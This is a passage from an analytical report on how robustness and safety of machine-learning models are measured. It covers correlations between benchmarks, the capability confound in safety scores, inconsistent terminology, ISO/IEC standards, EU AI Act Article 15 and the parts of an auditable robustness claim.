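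The accuracies agree because P and Q are better at reading X-rays in general, which helps on every test. A buyer who wants the most accurate classifier at the new hospital can still use the blur results, but a researcher can't use them to conclude that training against blur will help at new hospitals, because the 0.9 comes from general ability.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 means that two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both measures about 86% of the time. At 0.65 the figure is 73%, and at 0.2 it is 57%, which is close to chance. Small samples can also produce strong correlations by accident. If five models are ranked at random on each measure, the correlation between the two rankings is at least 0.8, positive or negative, 13% of the time.

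### 326 image classifiers

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 published ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including these four:

| Quality | Measure |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept under two gradient attacks |
| Corruption robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept on ImageNet-C |
| Shift robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept on artworks, sketches, stylized images, edge drawings and silhouettes |
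| Calibration | Combination of two calibration errors |

Adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with any of the other three measures. The p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the measures were unrelated, was 0.84 for corruption and 0.15 for shift. With 326 models, those p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.01 and 0.08 in absolute value.

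Calibration was related to shift robustness but not to the other two kinds of robustness. But good shift robustness does not guarantee good calibration. Vision-language models kept all of their normal accuracy on the unfamiliar images, while similar standard models kept 56%, yet the vision-language models had calibration errors more than seven times as large.

A correlation near zero across all 326 models can hide relationships within groups. The more adversarially robust models were less robust to corruption and shift among convolutional networks (an older design that slides small filters across an image), but more robust to both among Transformers (the design that also underlies language models). The negative relationship appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, not in those trained on a larger one.

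The choice of models can therefore decide the result. An earlier study by Liu and others found that adversarial robustness correlates with both corruption robustness and shift robustness. When Hesse and colleagues restricted their analysis to similar models, they got correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, respectively. Both studies may be right about the models they tested, but the larger one is the better guide for a buyer comparing classifiers of many designs.

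Even two measures of adversarial robustness agreed only moderately. Hesse and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the original. One long training recipe raised the score from 0.12 to 0.47 under the simpler attacks, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain probably arose because the simpler attacks failed. Adversarial robustness measured with AutoAttack also had no significant link with robustness to corruption or shift, or with calibration.

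### Training against one kind of change

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested what happens when you train a network to resist one kind of change, which correlations across published models don't show. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, they used small networks that sorted photographs into five kinds of animal. They trained some on attacked images and one on images altered by ten common perturbations, such as noise, blur and rotation. Their score is again the share of normal accuracy that a network keeps.

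| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on common perturbations | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Average of ten common perturbations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to common perturbations and robustness to attacks are independent. Their evidence is convincing in one direction, since a network that resisted all ten common perturbations still had almost no resistance to an attack. It is less convincing in the other direction, where the average score for common perturbations stayed at 0.85 because large gains on noise and blur offset losses on contrast and position.

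The average depends on which corruptions are included. Laugros and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no rotations or shifts in position. As a hypothetical illustration, if all these noises and blurs behaved like the ones in the table, an average over those seven plus brightness and contrast would rise from 0.82 to 0.91 after adversarial training. But in the eleven pairs that Hesse and colleagues compared, adversarial training did not raise the ImageNet-C score, which went from 0.66 to 0.62.

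Robustness to one kind of disturbance did carry over to similar kinds. A network trained on one kind of noise kept at least 96% of its accuracy on two other kinds, and a network trained on one kind of blur kept at least 89% on three other kinds. Training on one attack also helped against other attacks, though the benefit varied more.

### From artificial damage to new photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether resistance to software-made changes predicts effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after a natural shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, effective robustness had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with resistance to image corruptions and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. Resistance to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness.

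The link may be weak partly because the models differed so little in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for their other natural shifts. No single artificial test predicted robustness to all of them. Resistance to attacks was the best predictor of stability between neighbouring video frames, while resistance to brightness changes and blur was among the better predictors of robustness on new photographs. However, training on brighter or blurrier images gave no substantial gain on new photographs, so those correlations don't point to a useful training method.

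Artworks were an exception. On a set of paintings, sculptures and similar images, training with a combination of artificial distortions gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without adversarial training. Artworks and drawings make up most of the shift measure that Hesse and colleagues use, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a network will do well on ordinary photographs from a new camera.

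### Safety scores and general capability

General ability complicates comparisons of language models too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from it. Their title is a word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put all the scores on the same scale.
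2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation and serves as the capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety score arranged so that higher means safer.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
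|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | 0.20 |
| Refusing requests reworded to get past safeguards, three tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not flattering the user | −0.67 |
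| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that has a 0.8 correlation with capability ranks models much as another capability test would. The computing power used in training predicted the ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores about equally well, so a company could expect better results on both just by training a bigger model.

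The name of the property a benchmark measures does not reliably indicate which group the benchmark falls into. Papers use both the Brier score and calibration error to measure calibration, but across language models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and calibration error only 0.20. In the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, most of the rise in overall reliability came from the Brier score, so some of that rise may only reflect the rise in accuracy.

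The relation between adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy also depends on the test and the choice of models. Across 63 adversarially trained models, Ren and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose unaltered photographs count as "natural adversarial examples", but −0.42 with accuracy under projected gradient descent. Hesse and colleagues, whose models mostly had no adversarial training, found a positive relation between accuracy and adversarial robustness.

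### Can a safety gain come from capability?

A safety gain can be real even when the benchmark score correlates highly with capability. Newer cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, but a brake test still measures braking. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues go too far when they treat a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety property, because two separate properties can improve together.

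They accept part of this objection. If a benchmark measures a real safety property that rises with capability, they expect later models to have more of it, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They add that overall risk may still rise, because more capable models also contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

A developer who credits a safety technique for a good score should compare the same model with and without it, or compare models of similar capability. A buyer needs to know which risks the benchmark leaves out, but doesn't need to know what caused the score.

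The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, and newer evidence on agents is less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models and found that the link between safety and a combined score for general knowledge depended on the safety metric. It also shows that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, resisting harmful tasks on the benchmark AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with correctly recognising safe behaviour on another benchmark, R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. But random rankings of seven models would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven, and with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Even the later figure is uncertain, since leaving out the models from one of the eight organisations could move it anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39.

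### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found even less agreement among four benchmarks across 12 models. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third, AgentDojo.

The paper measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and found a value of 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though the difference was not significant. The paper interprets this as a sign that the benchmarks measure independent kinds of safety. Noise may also contribute to the low agreement, because most of the tests used only 50 items per model. A model with a true failure rate of 50% could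 easily score from 36% to 64% on such a test, which is enough to change the ranking of similar models.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and calculated a generalizability coefficient, G. In its simplest form,

G = variance between models / (variance between models + model-by-benchmark variance / number of benchmarks)

The model-by-benchmark variance is large when a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another. If G is 1, models would rank the same way on other benchmarks of this kind as they do by average score. If G is 0, the average score doesn't help predict how they would rank there.

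In March 2026, Gringras reported a G of 0.000, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe as near-zero generalizability. But the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.752, or from no generalization to good generalization, so the result is inconclusive. Even at the top of that interval, an average would need at least six benchmarks of the same kind to reach a G of 0.8. The data don't justify relying on a combined safety score from four benchmarks, but they don't prove that such a score is worthless.

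Gringras also found that a score may not predict the score on the same questions in another format. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 points. One model scored 83% safe on a bias benchmark with the answer options and 99% without them. Scaffolds mattered less. Two of the three barely changed the scores, and much of the decline with the third occurred because it dropped the answer options when it split up a task.

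### Reconciling the two results

Many safety benchmarks correlate with capability but agree little with each other, largely because some of those correlations are positive and others negative. If capability is all that two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with capability. Using the figures from Ren and colleagues, that is 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.66, for ETHICS and TruthfulQA. For TruthfulQA and the ambiguous questions of a bias benchmark called BBQ, it is 0.81 × (−0.37), or about −0.30. A set of benchmarks that mixes truthfulness with bias, as the one in Gringras does, should therefore show little overall agreement.

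Whether one score predicts another also depends on the range of models compared. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time, so they differed greatly in capability. Gringras compared six leading models, which are closer in capability, and their particular strengths and weaknesses influenced the ranking more. A safety score that separates a tiny model from a large one may not help choose between two leading ones.

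### Which substitutions the evidence permits

| Known result | Used to predict | Does the evidence permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on standard photographs | Ranking on new photographs of similar objects | Yes, for ordinary models |
| Robustness to one kind of noise or blur | Robustness to another of the same family | Yes, in the small networks tested |
| Score under simple attacks | Score under AutoAttack | Only as a rough first filter |
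| Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness or calibration | No, unless shown for the same family of models |
| Corruption robustness | Effective robustness on new photographs | No |
| Brier score | Which of several models is best calibrated | No |
| Knowledge of ethics or facts | Refusing cleverly worded harmful requests | No |
| One refusal benchmark | Another on a concrete harm such as fraud | Roughly, and best for very safe or very unsafe models |
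| One agent-safety benchmark | Another that tests different behaviour | No |

Each "yes" applies to the order of the models, not their scores. Taori and colleagues could predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly from ordinary accuracy, but every ordinary model did worse on the new photographs. A hospital could use such a relation to choose between two classifiers, but it would still have to measure the chosen one's error rate on its own patients.

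All these studies compare one test with another, so a correlation of 0.9 between two benchmarks would not show that either predicts failures or injuries in use. Showing that would require records of what happened after people started using the models.

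## Why studies choose different measures, and how standards define the words

One score rarely predicts another, so readers would benefit if researchers agreed on what to measure. Researchers choose different measures, often for good reasons but sometimes for weaker ones.

### Uses and data

*Lost in Vagueness*, by Roberta Tamponi and colleagues, compares two studies of medical image classifiers. In the first, researchers attacked a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured the change in AUROC, which here is the probability that a diseased image gets a higher score than a healthy one. A drop of 0.1 would suggest that the classifier has trouble with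 tampering in the first study and with new patients in the second.

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology and the X-ray model has to work on new populations. This explanation is incomplete, because someone could tamper with a chest X-ray too, and the kidney classifier will also be used on patients from new hospitals. The choice of test may reflect the researchers' interests as much as the hospitals' needs.

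The use also determines which errors matter. Suppose a children's video service has 1,000 videos, 100 of them harmful. Filter P lets through 600 videos, all harmless. Filter Q lets through 890 harmless videos and 20 harmful ones. Q classifies 97% of the videos correctly and P only 70%, but many parents would choose P. They care about precision, the share of the videos shown that are harmless, which is 100% for P and 98% for Q. A shop that wants to spot thieves may instead accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves.

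The type of data narrows the choice further, since a change too small to see in an image has no exact counterpart in a table of blood results. The supply of labels also limits what a team can measure. A team with new X-rays but no diagnoses can't calculate accuracy on them, but it can count how many of the model's answers change when it blurs the images. It will measure robustness as the Oslo team did, even if it would have preferred Lisbon's definition.

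### Tools and benchmarks within reach

Researchers probably also tend to measure what existing software can measure. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* examined 28 free tools and found that most deal only with adversarial attacks and only three target large language models, so a newcomer looking for a robustness test will mostly find ways to attack a classifier. The study's search for tools may exaggerate this pattern, because its keywords came from the documentation of 11 known tools, most of them collections of attacks. The study measured how well people maintain the tools rather than which tests researchers chose, so any effect on their choices is an inference.

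Only five of the tools had a change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. AutoAttack, the usual test of adversarial robustness, was not one of them. An old tool may stop working with newer versions of the software it depends on, which would push people towards the few that somebody maintains. But leaving a standard test unchanged keeps scores from different years comparable.

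Researchers also reuse test questions. In the audit mentioned in the first section, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 43% of the benchmarks took at least some items from earlier ones, and 39% used at least some data because it was easy to get. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

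Convenience has more influence when nobody has settled what the test should measure. Bean and colleagues found a definition in 78% of the 445 benchmarks, but judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. This means that about 22% of all the benchmarks had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had a widely agreed one. For the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa.

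### Scores that are easy to compute and compare

Benchmarks most often score an answer by checking whether it exactly matches a stored one. In the same review, 81% of benchmarks did this for at least some answers, and 41% used no other method. A language model served as a judge in 17%, and 13% used human ratings. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, and model judges are probably more common now.

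Exact matching is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it can distort a robustness score. If rewording a question changes a model's answer from "500 mg" to "0.5 g", exact matching counts this as a loss of accuracy, although the dose is the same. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which are usually harder to score. Effort doesn't explain every choice, however. Only 16% of the papers used an estimate of uncertainty or ran a statistical test to compare results, although adding such an estimate takes little work.

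Researchers also keep old measures so that readers can compare new results with earlier ones. Someone who tests a new defence on CIFAR-10 at an unusual perturbation size will find few published scores to compare it with, even if that size is sensible. The study of robustness tools took all 12 of its measures of upkeep from earlier work, partly for comparability and partly to avoid choosing measures after seeing the results. But an old measure can stop testing what it was designed to test, as ImageNet-C did once models were trained on images like those in the test.

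### Incentives to publish

Companies and researchers gain from publishing good scores, and a team with several scores can publish the one that makes its model look best. In the earlier example of two classifiers at a new hospital, model B was less accurate than model A at both hospitals but scored better on three other measures of robustness.

There is little direct evidence of how such incentives affect the choice of measure. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. One thought companies often publish such benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign" and saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score. The participants in industry said their safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, not on published benchmarks. Five people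 can't represent a field, but their accounts suggest that published safety scores may have had little influence on decisions to release products.

The interviews also showed that measures can differ for a legitimate reason, which is that people disagree about harm. One developer of a mental-health benchmark held group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another developer saw disagreement as part of the subject, since people in different cultures may recognise different stereotypes. The first approach naturally leads to a single safety score, while the second would lead to separate scores for different groups of raters, so results from the two approaches would be hard to compare.

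### "Validation", a word with two meanings

Researchers have measured this kind of confusion for another word, "validation". Developers of a medical classifier usually tune it on one set of images, by comparing versions and settings, and then test the finished version on another. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) examined 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images that used the word for at least one of these steps.

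| Meaning of "validation" | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 118 | 58.7% |
| Testing | 74 | 36.8% |
| Both | 9 | 4.5% |

A reader who sees "92% accuracy in validation" therefore can't tell whether the figure comes from a fair test. If it comes from tuning, it may be the highest score, reached by luck, among 20 versions whose true accuracy is 90%, as in the calculation in the section on failure rates.

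Kim and colleagues trace the confusion over "validation" to its use for tuning in machine learning and for testing in medicine and everyday speech. But the share of papers that used the word only for tuning was nearly the same in medical journals (58.8%) as in others (58.3%). Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a single usage, and ask authors at least to explain the word early in the paper. They did not measure how often readers were misled.

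Standards can also use one word in two senses. In a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021) defines "validation" as confirming that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. The next entry defines "validation data" as data used to assess a candidate model, which happens during tuning.

### What "under any circumstances" would require

The same report defines an AI system as robust if it can keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". The committee kept the wording broad so it would also cover events such as hardware failure.

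No real model meets this definition because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, any model will perform worse on some dataset. The web-trained image model described earlier dropped from 99.8% to 24.6% accuracy when the images had stickers on them. Even a classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" fails to meet the definition, because its accuracy drops from 90% to 60% if the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 40%.

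The definition makes more sense as a goal than as a test, and the report's procedure uses it that way. Evaluators first state which properties matter and how they will measure them. They then plan and run the tests, and judge the results by the criteria they chose at the start. According to ISO/IEC, each current method assesses only one aspect of robustness. The report lists reliability and safety among the desirable properties of an AI system but defines neither, so readers need other sources, such as the IEC's general definition of reliability.

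In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of a later part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical tests. The draft repeats the definition but divides robustness into several properties. It separates robustness under unusual conditions within the intended use from robustness under conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an unusual condition within the intended use, while an Austrian speaker is outside it. The draft also distinguishes stability, where the output must not change, from sensitivity, where it may change within limits.

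Under the draft, a team must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. This would prevent a vendor from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. But the draft contains no numerical limits for particular uses, so a vendor could still try to justify a 20-point drop.

The draft also cites a quality standard that makes robustness part of reliability, and one of the draft's examples shows how closely the two can overlap. A speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of men and women but is used by a group that is 80% men. Suppose it recognises 95% of men's words and 85% of women's. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged. ISO/IEC counts this change in the mix of speakers as a robustness concern, while a reliability engineer would call it a change in the operational profile.

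Another passage is harder to defend because it treats low entropy, which means that a model puts most of its probability on one answer, as a sign of robustness. By that measure, an overconfident network would look more robust than a well-calibrated one.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In Europe, these definitions have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act defines risk much as engineers do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and healthcare, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets no metric or threshold for robustness, so a company can't tell from the law what it has to demonstrate.

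Some vagueness is deliberate, because one law has to cover programs as different as school grading software and heart monitors. The law leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

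The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation is positive, and to deal with comments in the next version. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

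The plan for robustness has also changed. An entry in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, put accuracy and robustness in one part of a planned standard. A newer DIN entry gives accuracy its own part, on which work began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector.

Tamponi and colleagues point out that researchers also use other definitions because copyright keeps standards from being freely available. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

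The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. According to the National Law Review, the amendment that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. An X-ray classifier would usually belong to the second group.

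### One definition or many

Tamponi and colleagues propose two layers of standards. General standards would set common terms and principles, and more detailed ones would list the changes that systems in each domain are likely to face. Standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended tests, and companies could propose additions so that the advice stays current.

The best argument for a single definition is that it makes comparison easy. If every vendor of X-ray software reported accuracy under the same blur, a hospital could easily rank the products. A single definition is also easier to maintain, and it gives vendors less freedom to choose a context that makes their product look good. The Commission's research centre wants a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants these general requirements to be clear enough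 for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider doing both hardly feasible.

Their doubt seems justified. Blur is irrelevant to a program that assesses borrowers, and a definition broad enough to cover both borrowers and X-rays would not help either vendor decide what to test. Engineers in older fields have not agreed on single definitions either; Ladkin counted about 40 for reliability.

The case for defining the words by context is therefore stronger, but a standard for each domain may still be too general. The kidney and tuberculosis classifiers are both used in medical imaging, yet their researchers ran completely different tests. A better compromise would be to require every claim to have the same four parts (target, modifier, domain and tolerance) and to set common values only for narrow tasks that many buyers share, such as finding pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. Someone other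 than the vendors should choose those values. This would take a lot of work for each task, and probably nobody would do it for rare uses, so buyers in those cases would have to judge the limits the vendor set.

### A claim that an auditor could check

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published in October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues say that such a claim should identify the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and an acceptance criterion, which is the result that counts as good enough. An auditor then judges whether the evidence supports that claim. Companies have a financial reason to take this seriously, because breaking the Act's rules for providers of high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

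Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the comments led to a 44th requirement, on components that outside suppliers control. The survey shows that practitioners find the list sensible, but it is weaker evidence that the list works, because agreeing with a requirement takes no effort and the team has not yet tested the list in real audits.

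A claim in an abstract can leave out a lot, as in this invented but typical example: "Our pneumonia classifier is accurate and robust under real-world conditions."

| Part of the claim | In the abstract | In a version that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our pneumonia classifier" | Version 2.1, with fixed weights |
| Behaviour | "Accurate and robust" | Agreement with the majority of three radiologists |
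| Conditions | "Real-world conditions" | A published blur filter at settings 1 to 3, on 2,000 adults' X-rays from one hospital's fixed machine |
| Acceptance criterion | None | Accuracy falls by no more than 7 points |

With the figures from earlier sections, the authors could write:

"Version 2.1 of our classifier agreed with the majority of three radiologists in 80% of cases on 2,000 adults' chest X-rays from one hospital's fixed machine. Blurring the images at filter settings 1 to 3 lowered this by at most 5 points (95% interval 3.3 to 6.7), within the 7-point limit we set in advance. On the hospital's portable machine, accuracy was only 62%."

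The interval follows from the number of answers that changed from right to wrong (10%) and from wrong to right (5%). With a limit of 5 points, the same test would have been inconclusive, because the true drop could be smaller or larger than that.

This version is much longer, and some of the details might have to move out of the abstract to meet a journal's word limit. An auditor's access determines how much they can check. An auditor who can only send images to the classifier can repeat the blur test if they have the images and the radiologists' readings. To confirm that the team chose the 7-point limit before seeing the results, the auditor would also need the team's dated internal records.
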